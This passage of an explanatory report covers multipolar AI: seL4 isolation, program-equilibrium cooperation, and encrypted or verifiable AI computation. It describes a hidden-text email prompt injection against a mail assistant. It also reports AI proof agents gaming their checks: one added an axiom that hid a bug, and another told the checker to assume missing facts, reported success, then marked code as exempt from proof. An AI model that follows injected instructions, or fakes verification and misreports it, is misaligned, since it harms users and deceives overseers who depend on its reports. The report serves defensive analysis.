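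Pacing is not purely multipolar either, because a rule that binds every laboratory needs an enforcer. But the enforcer would control only the speed of research, and the companies would keep their own models, customers and purposes. An American rule would also not bind Chinese developers, and Gan's calculations leave out foreign rivals.

Gan found one other way to slow the race. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. The laboratories would then choose the coordinated pace without anyone imposing it. This result appeals to supporters of open AI, but the model includes only the danger that developers lose control of their own systems. It omits the danger at the centre of the n-actor calculation, that strangers use the published findings to build weapons. Real laboratories would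 also publish late and withhold some findings, and either practice would restore part of the incentive to race.

### What theory can settle

Theoretical models can rule out some bad arguments. A crowded race to build one dominant AI does not show that many coexisting AI systems must be dangerous, and it is a mistake to multiply the risks of many actors while assuming that a single controller has none. Such models can also identify the quantities that matter, such as how fast the lag shrinks and how closely failures are correlated.

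Every race model above takes the danger of AI as an input rather than estimating it, and sometimes the conclusion depends on the value chosen. In Gan's calibration, no level of commercial competition makes laboratories settle on the assumed racing speed if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. That probability is a judgement about systems nobody has built. Researchers can already observe the lag, however, and check whether it shortens as AI takes over more of the research.

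Even with perfect measurements of the risks, people would still disagree about values, such as how much additional risk of a plague is worth accepting to avoid a given risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone has to make that decision, and under a singleton it would be the same people who hold its power.

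## Mathematical proofs about isolated software and about programs that read each other's code

Two of the proposed technologies rest on theorems about computer programs, and a machine can check some of these theorems line by line. Duettmann relies on both technologies in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, using isolated software to contain break-ins and programs that read each other's code to enforce agreements.

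### Giving a program only the rights it needs

Most software runs with every right its user has. An AI mail assistant that runs this way on a laptop can read any file, delete any message and send email to any address. Suppose a stranger sends an email with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward all recent password-reset messages. The language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate instructions from other text. If the assistant follows the hidden instruction, the stranger gains the owner's full rights.

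A capability system restricts the rights of the assistant instead of trying to make it immune to tricks. A capability is an unforgeable token that grants a specific right over a specific thing, such as reading a particular folder. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, keeps the tokens in memory that ordinary programs can't write to. A program can refer to a token only by its position in the program's own list, so it can't invent or guess one.

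Under the principle of least authority, each component gets only the tokens its task requires. The owner could split the assistant in two. The part with the language model gets one token for reading the inbox and another for adding to the drafts folder. A small conventional program holds the token for sending, and it sends a draft only after the owner approves it. The white text may still fool the model, but the model cannot forward anything itself.

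This protection weakens as the assistant's task broadens. An owner who wants the assistant to answer mail unattended has to let it both read and send, which are the permissions the attack requires. The owner could limit sending to known correspondents, or move password resets to a folder the assistant can't open. But someone has to think of these restrictions, because a theorem won't provide them.

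### What the seL4 proofs cover

A fault in the kernel can make every token useless, so the kernel is the natural place to start with proofs. seL4, which Duettmann holds up as a model, is a microkernel, meaning it handles only basics such as memory, processor time and messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly (instructions written directly for the processor), according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Linux has tens of millions of lines.

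The central seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows, on any input and in any state the kernel can reach. The specification is a mathematical description of what each kernel operation should do. The proof rules out crashes and undefined behaviour, including the memory errors that attackers often exploit. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks every step, so nobody has to trust the people who wrote the proof.

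Further proofs build on the specification to establish three properties, which Ryan Barry of the company Proofcraft lists in the *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Without authorisation, an application can't modify another's data (integrity) or learn its information (confidentiality), and it can't interfere with another's access to resources (availability). Barry's team recently extended these proofs to 64-bit Arm processors.

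The original verification alone took about 20 person-years. Zhang and colleagues count roughly 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for every line of C. He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a lower figure of over 100,000 lines in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*.

The theorems hold only if the hardware behaves as documented, the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct, and something else restrains devices that write directly to memory, such as network cards. The proofs also assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. At the 2026 summit, Riverside Research had only a preliminary idea for proving a version that schedules programs across multiple cores. The compiler, which turns C into processor instructions, is less of a worry because a separate tool can check the compiled kernel against the C code.

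The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, which is a more serious gap. Programs that share a processor also share its caches (small, fast stores of recently used data), so one program can learn about another by measuring how long its own memory reads take. Rob Sison's summit abstract describes ongoing work at UNSW Sydney to prove that seL4 can close these timing channels.

### The DARPA helicopter test

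The best practical evidence for seL4 comes from a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A red team of professional attackers tried to take over a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, the team had all the relevant documentation and source code, and assessed the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases.

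At first, the attackers won easily. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that Boeing's engineers were confident in their helicopter until the red team broke into its computer system and from there into the flight-control computer. The defenders had already rewritten about 80,000 of a quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code with formal methods and partitioned its mission computer, and they then applied the same approach to the helicopter. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the project log of the group behind seL4, records a successful flight in July 2015 with seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer.

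The red team then had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then let it start from inside the partition that ran the camera, but it could not break out or disrupt anything else. The defenders repeated the test in flight with two test pilots on board, and the result was the same. In August 2021 DARPA also let hackers at the DEF CON conference attack the quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the seL4 researchers, announced that they had failed comprehensively.

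The test was unusually hard because the attackers had the source code, started inside the system and had beaten the same vehicles before. But all these accounts come from the sponsor and the developers, and the test can't show how much of the security came from seL4 and how much from the rewritten code. Six weeks is also much less time than a hostile state could devote to an attack.

DARPA calls the camera partition's function non-critical. However, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the helicopter's camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the aircraft can then circle that point. In this mode, an attacker who controlled the camera might not need to leave the partition. The attacker could send false coordinates through a channel that the designers opened on purpose,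 which would not violate any isolation theorem.

### Whether AI makes such proofs cheaper

Very few organisations can spend 20 person-years on a few thousand lines of code. AI is starting to reduce the work needed, although by how much depends on what people ask it to do.

Several groups have tested AI on theorems from the seL4 proof. In a study by He and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed on a theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. The researchers had more success with a small specialised model that suggests one step at a time, while conventional tools repair bad steps and discard dead ends. This system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark and reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. A model by Zhang and colleagues, small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers, proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. In both studies,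 however, people had already done a large part of the job by working out which statements to prove and supplying the supporting definitions and lemmas.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching and that was not designed for verification.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
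|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Labour | About 20 person-years | 102 days, with many AI agents |
| Processor cores | One | Several |
| Confidentiality between programs | Proved, except for timing | Not proved |

If both authors worked on the project throughout, it took a little over half a person-year, roughly one thirty-fifth of the labour for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich could draw on what researchers had learned since seL4. On the other hand, their proof covers several cores running at once and goes down to the individual bytes of the compiled kernel. It also uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it.

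People still did the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their paper, and they found the agents bad at inventing useful abstractions. Some agents spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. One failed to spot a bug and added an axiom that hid it. Near the end, when asked whether every part was complete, an agent disclosed that the theorem about surviving crashes was empty because it assumed a fresh disk after each reboot. The agent had already recorded the problem in a long document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read in full.

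Other projects report savings of a similar size or larger. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify security software, including encryption routines. One of these took about six hours of human supervision, while comparable work had taken a junior developer about six weeks. Philipp puts the saving at 20 to 40 times but calls this single comparison illustrative. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) presents a system that produced code and proofs for all seven distributed database specifications it was tested on, at an average of 6.8 hours and $106 each. General coding agents succeeded on only two of the seven.

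These models may have seen old proofs during training, which would inflate their scores. *RAIN* (2026) partly addresses this concern, because its proof agent succeeded on over 90% of the theorems in a code repository published after the release of the language model it used. So AI seems to be cutting the cost of proof by a factor of ten or more, at least for experts who already know what they want to prove.

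### What the proofs leave out

When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the weak point, because a proof only shows that the code matches it. In Philipp's project, an agent writing the login protocol SSH swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. The code passed every proof because nobody had written the correct order into the specification. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with another SSH implementation. Agents can also avoid proving what they were asked to prove. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't complete some proofs, it told the checker to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned that command, the agent started marking parts of the code as exempt from proof.

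These proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as described. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the standard formal description of the RISC-V processor. The description allowed one core to accidentally restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn. They reported this, and the maintainers agreed that it was an error. Even if the description is correct, a manufacturing defect or a stray particle can still flip a bit in a real chip.

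Isolation theorems don't cover what a neural network does inside its compartment, which is their most important omission for AI. They hold for any program, which makes them attractive here because nobody has to understand the network to confine it. For the same reason, they guarantee little about the quality of its output.

The xv6 theorem guarantees that an untrusted program run in the sandbox can't damage the kernel or change any files except those the user has already opened for it. But until the next reboot, the theorem guarantees nothing about the text on the screen, because the program could print a fake command prompt and wait for the user to type into it. A confined mail assistant could likewise write a false summary of a contract, and its owner might sign. Ruling this out by proof would require a mathematical definition of an honest summary, which nobody has.

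### A prisoner's dilemma between programs

Isolation limits the harm that AI systems can do to each other, but it doesn't help their owners reach agreements. Game theorists study that problem using the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest example of a multipolar trap. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists your payoff first and the other player's second.

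| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). So both defect and get 1, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz has each player submit a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the other's source code and then makes the move for its player. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

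A very simple program escapes the dilemma: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise defect." If both players submit it, both get 3. Neither has a reason to switch to a different program, because the other program will then defect and the player who switched will get at most 1. This works without reputation, repeated dealings or a court. However, Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one program makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

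The obvious improvement is to look at what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it. Running it doesn't work, because it might run yours in turn, and the two could go on running each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids this problem. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

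It is far from obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and this could easily leave both waiting for a proof that doesn't exist. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. It concerns proof systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P outright. The argument runs as follows:

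1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose P has a proof. Then each FairBot's search finds a proof that the other cooperates.
3. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates, so both do, and P is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 use nothing except the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry out the same reasoning. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
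6. Both searches find this proof, and both programs cooperate.

The two FairBots can have different authors and share no text, so they can cooperate in far more cases than programs that follow the exact-copy rule. Another design cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Two such programs always cooperate, because every chain of simulations eventually ends in an outright "cooperate". At ε = 5%, a player who always defects against this design earns about 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other.

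### Limited computers and surprising results

The FairBot described above may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version stops after checking every proof up to a fixed length. Critch proved that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is large enough, even though each has to find a proof about a search as long as its own. The proof they need grows much more slowly than the limit, so it eventually fits. But the theorem only shows that a large enough limit exists, and trying every possible proof of even a hundred characters is far beyond any computer.

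Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell then presented a counterintuitive result in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022). Two programs with a more trusting default, which cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, defect against each other. The six steps above prove this if "defect" replaces "cooperate" throughout. The trusting programs get 1 each, while the suspicious FairBots get 3. Critch, Dennis and Russell think the lesson also applies to organisations that can read each other's rules, such as companies with published bylaws.

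Programs that read each other's code can also sustain cooperation on unfair terms. Suppose one player's program always cooperates and the other's cooperates only 40% of the time, and each defects against any program other than this exact partner. The first player earns 1.2 on average and the second earns 4.2. This is also a program equilibrium, because the first player would get only 1 by switching programs. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria include a wide range of such divisions, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee on its own.

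### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Until recently, nearly everyone who studied these games used handwritten programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested language models instead in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, with support from the Foresight Institute and other funders.

They first tested whether models can understand a strategy from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the class names were uninformative and for 84% when random strings replaced every name. These results are impressive, but the people who wrote the programs weren't trying to fool a reader.

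In a second experiment, copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each program had played ten rounds, the models could study the opposing code and write a new version. This cycle ran ten times. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies didn't do substantially better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the pure score-maximisers took over.

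These results are limited evidence about program equilibrium, because players who meet for ten rounds can sustain cooperation by reciprocity, without reading any code. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first version, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A one-off game, where reciprocity can't help, would be a better test of Tennenholtz's idea.

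*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that read another player's program and predict what it will do. This avoids the intractable search through proofs but gives up FairBot's main advantage, which is that a valid proof can't mistake a defector for a cooperator. A model that misjudges one program in eight can make that mistake, and an opponent can look for programs that it misjudges.

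### From readable code to neural networks

The theorems apply only when someone can derive a program's behaviour from its code, and no one can do that for a neural network. Even if a company published every weight of its negotiating model, its partners would have billions of numbers but no way to prove that the model will keep a promise. FairBot would defect against such a model because it could not find a proof that the model would cooperate.

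The exact-copy rule works for weights, since two parties can compare files bit by bit. But their models would also need identical instructions, and models that represent different owners will rarely have them.

A more promising route is for the network to write a short conventional program that makes the commitment, as Kimi K2 did, so that the other side has to understand only the program. The commitment is binding only if the network cannot bypass the program, and isolation can help ensure this. A kernel such as seL4 could give the published program the token for making payments and withhold it from the network. The other side would also need proof that the distant machine is running the published program, which would have to come from cryptography and secure hardware. None of the projects described here has combined all these parts.

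### What each would need in practice

seL4 already has users in defence and industry, but mostly in vehicles and other embedded devices. AI companies run their models on large servers with many cores. In the seL4 summit abstracts, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney calls that setting underexplored and reports that the usual way of running seL4 on several cores can add around 50% to the cost of critical operations. Running a separate kernel on each core avoids much of this. The large drivers for AI chips would still lie outside the proofs, as would the rules that decide which rights an assistant gets.

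Buyers also need a reason to ask for proofs. One summit panel described a deadlock in which nobody invests in verification without a market, no market develops unless authorities require verification, and authorities won't require an immature technology. European law may ease this deadlock. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products. June Andronick of Proofcraft reports that the drafters of the Act's operating-system standard have accepted three additions that recognise formal verification. Without these additions, the maker of a verified kernel would have had to produce weaker kinds of evidence as well.

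Cooperation through readable code is much further from use. It still has to be tested in one-off games, with more than two players, and with programs written to deceive. Owners would also have to be willing to publish their negotiating programs, which may reveal the worst terms they would accept. Even then, the 4.2 to 1.2 bargain remains possible, because a company strong enough to publish its program first and refuse to change it could force everyone else to accept a poor deal or go without one.

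## The measured cost of private and verifiable AI computation

Parties that cooperate may need to pool their data as well as check which program a partner's machine is running. Ten hospitals might train a better diagnostic model together than any of them could alone, but the obvious way is to send all their records to one organisation, which then holds data the others lack. Several cryptographic methods and some specialised chips let parties compute together without gathering the data in one place, and check a rival's claims without seeing its secrets.

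Singh, Lu and colleagues list privacy and verifiability among five problems that a decentralised AI system has to solve in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*. Working methods exist for both, but they slow a model down by anywhere from a few percent to a factor of 10,000 or more.

### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, a client encrypts two numbers, a server adds or multiplies the encrypted numbers without being able to read them, and the client decrypts the result to get the sum or product. A language model's computation is mostly addition and multiplication, so a server can in principle run the model on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer.

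Much of the cost comes from operations that the encryption scheme handles poorly. CKKS, the usual scheme for language models, allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh the ciphertext, a slow step called bootstrapping. It also can't divide or calculate exponentials, which a language model needs in every layer, so engineers substitute polynomials. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a bound in which the polynomial's degree grows in proportion to the range of inputs it must cover. A single unusually large value inside the model therefore slows the calculation for every value. To avoid this, they apply a rotation to the model's weights beforehand, which spreads large values over many coordinates.

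The system hides the prompt, the answer and all intermediate results from the server, but not the prompt's length. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted. The security argument assumes that the server follows the protocol, so the client has no protection against a server that secretly runs a worse model.

Fan and colleagues ran a prompt of 128 tokens (about 100 words) through Meta's Llama-3-8B in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip. An adaptation of an earlier system took 1,652 seconds. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model, prompt length and chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight chips. Eight chips are less than four times as fast as one because many steps have to happen in order.

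You et al. give no unencrypted time, so the comparison here uses a rough estimate. An H100 takes about 5 milliseconds to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory, and about as long to do the arithmetic. An unencrypted run should therefore take 5 to 20 milliseconds, which makes the encrypted run roughly 5,000 to 20,000 times slower.

That covers only reading the prompt and producing the first token of the answer. A 200-token reply needs about 200 passes through the model, one after another. *Cachemir* (2026) shortens the later passes by storing encrypted results from earlier tokens. Its speed advantage over rival systems is less certain, because the paper estimates their times from operation counts instead of measuring them.

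### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several servers each calculate on a piece of the data that reveals nothing by itself. The simplest version is additive secret sharing. Suppose a clinic wants two servers to calculate with the secret numbers x = 7 and y = 5, and only the last two digits of any result count. To share x, the clinic gives server 1 a random number, 62, and gives server 2 the number 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which ends in 07. Either share alone is compatible with every x from 0 to 99, so neither server learns anything about x.

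| | True value | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| y | 5 | 91 | 14 |
| x + y | 12 | 53 | 59 |
| 3x | 21 | 86 | 35 |
| a (random) | 4 | 70 | 34 |
| b (random) | 9 | 20 | 89 |
| ab | 36 | 51 | 85 |
| xy | 35 | 19 | 16 |

Each server can add its shares, or multiply them by a known number such as 3, without contacting the other. Multiplying two secrets is harder. A helper first hands out shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. The servers then tell each other their shares of x − a and y − b, which come to 3 and −4. These differences give nothing away because a and b are random and the servers use them only once. The product follows from an identity:

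xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 36 + 27 − 16 − 12 = 35

Server 1 computes 51 + 3 × 20 − 4 × 70 − 12 = −181, which is equivalent to 19. Server 2 leaves out the final −12 and computes 85 + 3 × 89 − 4 × 34 = 216, which is equivalent to 16. The two shares add up to 35.

Every such multiplication requires messages, and a language model performs an enormous number of these multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the method's overhead to this communication. The calculation itself is also slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested very small networks with no network delay and still found much higher latency than for plain inference.

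The method can hide the prompt from the model's owner and the weights from the customer. This protection fails if the servers collude, since anyone with both shares can add them to recover the hidden data. It is therefore more credible when rivals own the two servers than when one company owns both.

*EncFormer* (2026) combines this method with homomorphic encryption. It runs BERT and GPT-2, two families of small, older language models, about 30,000 times slower than plain inference, so a calculation that normally takes 4 to 9 milliseconds takes two to five minutes. *FuseFSS* (2026) does much of the work before the prompt arrives and cut the remaining time for BERT-large on 128 tokens from about 4.0 to 3.0 seconds. Three seconds is about 330 times the 9.1 milliseconds that *EncFormer* reports for the plain model, although the two papers used different chips and the figure excludes the advance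 preparation.

### Proofs of which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof assures the customer about which model produced the reply, though the provider can still read the prompt. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different weights. It then runs the model, records the intermediate results, and expresses each step as an equation. Random challenges test the equations together, and a false step would almost certainly fail. The proof is zero-knowledge if random masks stop it from revealing anything about the weights.

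A random test can check a computation with far less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Multiplying them again takes n³ multiplications, or 125 billion if n = 5,000. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes 3n² multiplications, or 75 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will very probably differ. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate forms of the same principle.

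In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary processing, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds.

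Progress has been very fast. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Maverick model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds for the same task.

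The prover in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. Solberg measured this ratio against a purpose-built engine, while Anthropic used standard serving software, so the two ratios don't show which prover is faster. At public prices for rented chips, a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. Solberg's proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices, whereas FlashProve by default checks only one token, and a shortened reply still passes. But Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

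Both systems prove that an output came from a modified model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the chip and the order of operations. On one standard text, Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider therefore has to serve the modified model to its customers for the proof to apply to the outputs they receive.

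*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the served model unchanged and checking random samples of its calculations within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the work is false, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. The default settings put σ at one half and take 105 samples from each of three pools, which is enough to defeat a provider that retries an enormous number of times. However, a provider that falsifies slightly less than half of the work can pass every time. Lowering σ to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. So far, Song's prototype has needed 450 seconds of chip time for a proof about a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

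Weaker guarantees can add almost no computing time. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, zkLLM. It assumes that different models leave distinguishable internal values, an assumption that a clever cheat might be able to defeat.

### Secure hardware

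Secure hardware replaces most of this mathematics with trust in a chip. The chip encrypts the memory that holds a program and its data, so the machine's owner can't read them. It also contains a private signing key from the manufacturer. When the program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it, a step called attestation. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the published program, and only then sends data.

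The model runs at nearly full speed because the chip decrypts data just before using it. In 2025 tests of Llama models on Nvidia's H100, throughput fell by less than 10%.

Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the model on a phone. Apple lists its server software in a public log, and a phone sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears there. Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Each company also designs much of its server hardware, so customers still have to trust a single company.

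In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on secure hardware, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The researchers placed an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory chips to observe or manipulate the traffic. Some of the attacks exposed protected data, and others recovered signing keys that an attacker could use to make an ordinary machine pass as a secure one. Intel and AMD replied that their products don't claim to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

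That is a reasonable answer for a customer who fears hackers, since data centres have guards and locks, but it is much less reassuring when the suspected attacker owns the data centre. Song also objects that attestation moves trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and ties the service to particular chips.

### Federated learning with differential privacy

In federated learning, a coordinator sends the current model to each participant, such as a hospital, which trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages these changes and starts another round. But the changes can reveal records, for example if the model memorises an unusual patient's record.

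Differential privacy limits this leakage by capping each contribution and adding random noise. A training procedure satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's records and any set S of possible results:

P(result in S with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without the person) + δ

With ε = 2, one person's records can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 7.4, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

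The noise added for differential privacy reduces a model's quality more than it slows training. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, with differential privacy at ε = 2. By Google's own account, it performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Its guarantee protects individual stretches of text, which is weaker than protecting everything about a person. Google trained the model centrally, so the comparison shows the effect of privacy but not of coordinating training across many sites.

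Singh and colleagues point out that the coordinator still controls who takes part and who gets access. Peer-to-peer versions remove the coordinator. In the usual arrangement every participant also receives the whole model, whereas in some internet training schemes no participant holds the full weights.

### Trask's encrypted network

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann describes how Andrew Trask of OpenMined would use homomorphic encryption to protect a model during training. The owner encrypts the network and sends it to a user, who trains it on unencrypted data without being able to read the weights. The owner then decrypts the network, encrypts it again with a different key, and sends it to the next user. The network's predictions are also encrypted, so a human with the secret key can choose which ones to decrypt. Duettmann sees this as a way to keep a human in the loop.

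This gives the human some control. No machine can carry out an instruction it can't decrypt, so the network can't send an email or move money by itself. But the key holder can't judge an answer without reading it, and a manipulative answer does its harm once someone reads it. Someone who has to decrypt 10,000 answers a day will probably automate the job, which removes the human from the process.

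The scheme must also be combined with other methods. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a different network and return it, so the owner needs proof that the user did the agreed training. Once decrypted, the trained network may also reveal records it has memorised, and preventing that requires differential privacy.

Who holds the key matters most for multipolarity. A network with a single key holder is as centralised as any closed model. A technique related to the secret sharing described above could split the key so that, for example, any three of five organisations would have to cooperate to decrypt an answer. That would limit each organisation's power, but they would still not know whether the answer was safe to read.

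### Checking agreements between rival developers

Developers who agree to slow down need ways to check each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. How much they would help depends on what the developers have promised.

A promise to serve only models that outsiders have evaluated is the easier kind to check. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verification, proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

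Inspectors could require proofs for only a sample of replies. If a provider commits to all its replies and then has to prove a random one in 1,000, proofs that cost 72 times as much as the replies themselves add only about 7% to its computing bill. Suppose the provider secretly used an unapproved model for 1% of a million replies. The thousand checks would include about ten of those replies on average, and the chance of missing them all would be about 0.004%.

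A limit on training is much harder to verify. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs about training that take 41 to 59 seconds for each 512-token challenge, on models with one to two billion parameters. A run on 10 trillion tokens contains about 20 billion stretches of that length, so inspectors could check only a tiny sample. Alternatively, secure chips could sign a log of their work and store fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors could then repeat a few randomly chosen intervals and check whether the results match.

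These methods can show what a particular machine did, but they can't rule out undisclosed work on other machines. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and its logs account for 95% of their capacity. In 90 days the unlogged 5% could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Inspectors therefore need a nearly complete count of chips as well as accurate logs. The developer also has physical access to its own chips, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models. An agreement between governments would probably also need tamper-evident enclosures and on-site inspections.

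### Whether health and finance would adopt first

The law often allows ordinary AI to process health and financial data, and Duettmann's case for starting with those sectors depends on the law preventing this. American health privacy rules let a hospital send records to a cloud company that signs a contract to protect them, and European law has a similar arrangement. Under such a contract, a hospital can legally use an ordinary AI model instead of an encrypted one, which is thousands of times slower. PYMNTS cites its own research in which 84% of healthcare firms expected to increase AI spending over the next year and none expected to cut it. That shows strong demand for AI in health, but not for encrypted AI in particular.

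Her suggestion is more convincing when several institutions need to combine records. A money launderer may spread transactions across five banks so that none of them sees the pattern, and the banks can't simply open their customers' accounts to one another. Hospitals that study a rare disease have a similar problem, and so do data cooperatives, which manage records for their members.

Singh and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption too slow for real-time diagnosis or fraud detection. They add that most methods assume all the data come from one source, while records from several owners are encrypted under different keys. An overnight search with a small statistical model is a more realistic first use.

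Adoption might also strengthen the largest AI companies. A hospital that can't send its records out has a reason to run a modest model on its own machines. If encryption made outside services safe, the hospital could become a frontier developer's customer instead.

### When each method becomes usable

A performance benchmark can show that a method is too slow for a use, such as a conversation at a minute per word, but not that people will adopt it once it is fast enough. A hospital, for example, also needs staff to manage the keys and a legal opinion on whether encrypted records still count as personal data. Apple and Google use secure hardware in consumer services despite its known weaknesses, which suggests that low overhead can matter more to adoption than the strongest guarantee.

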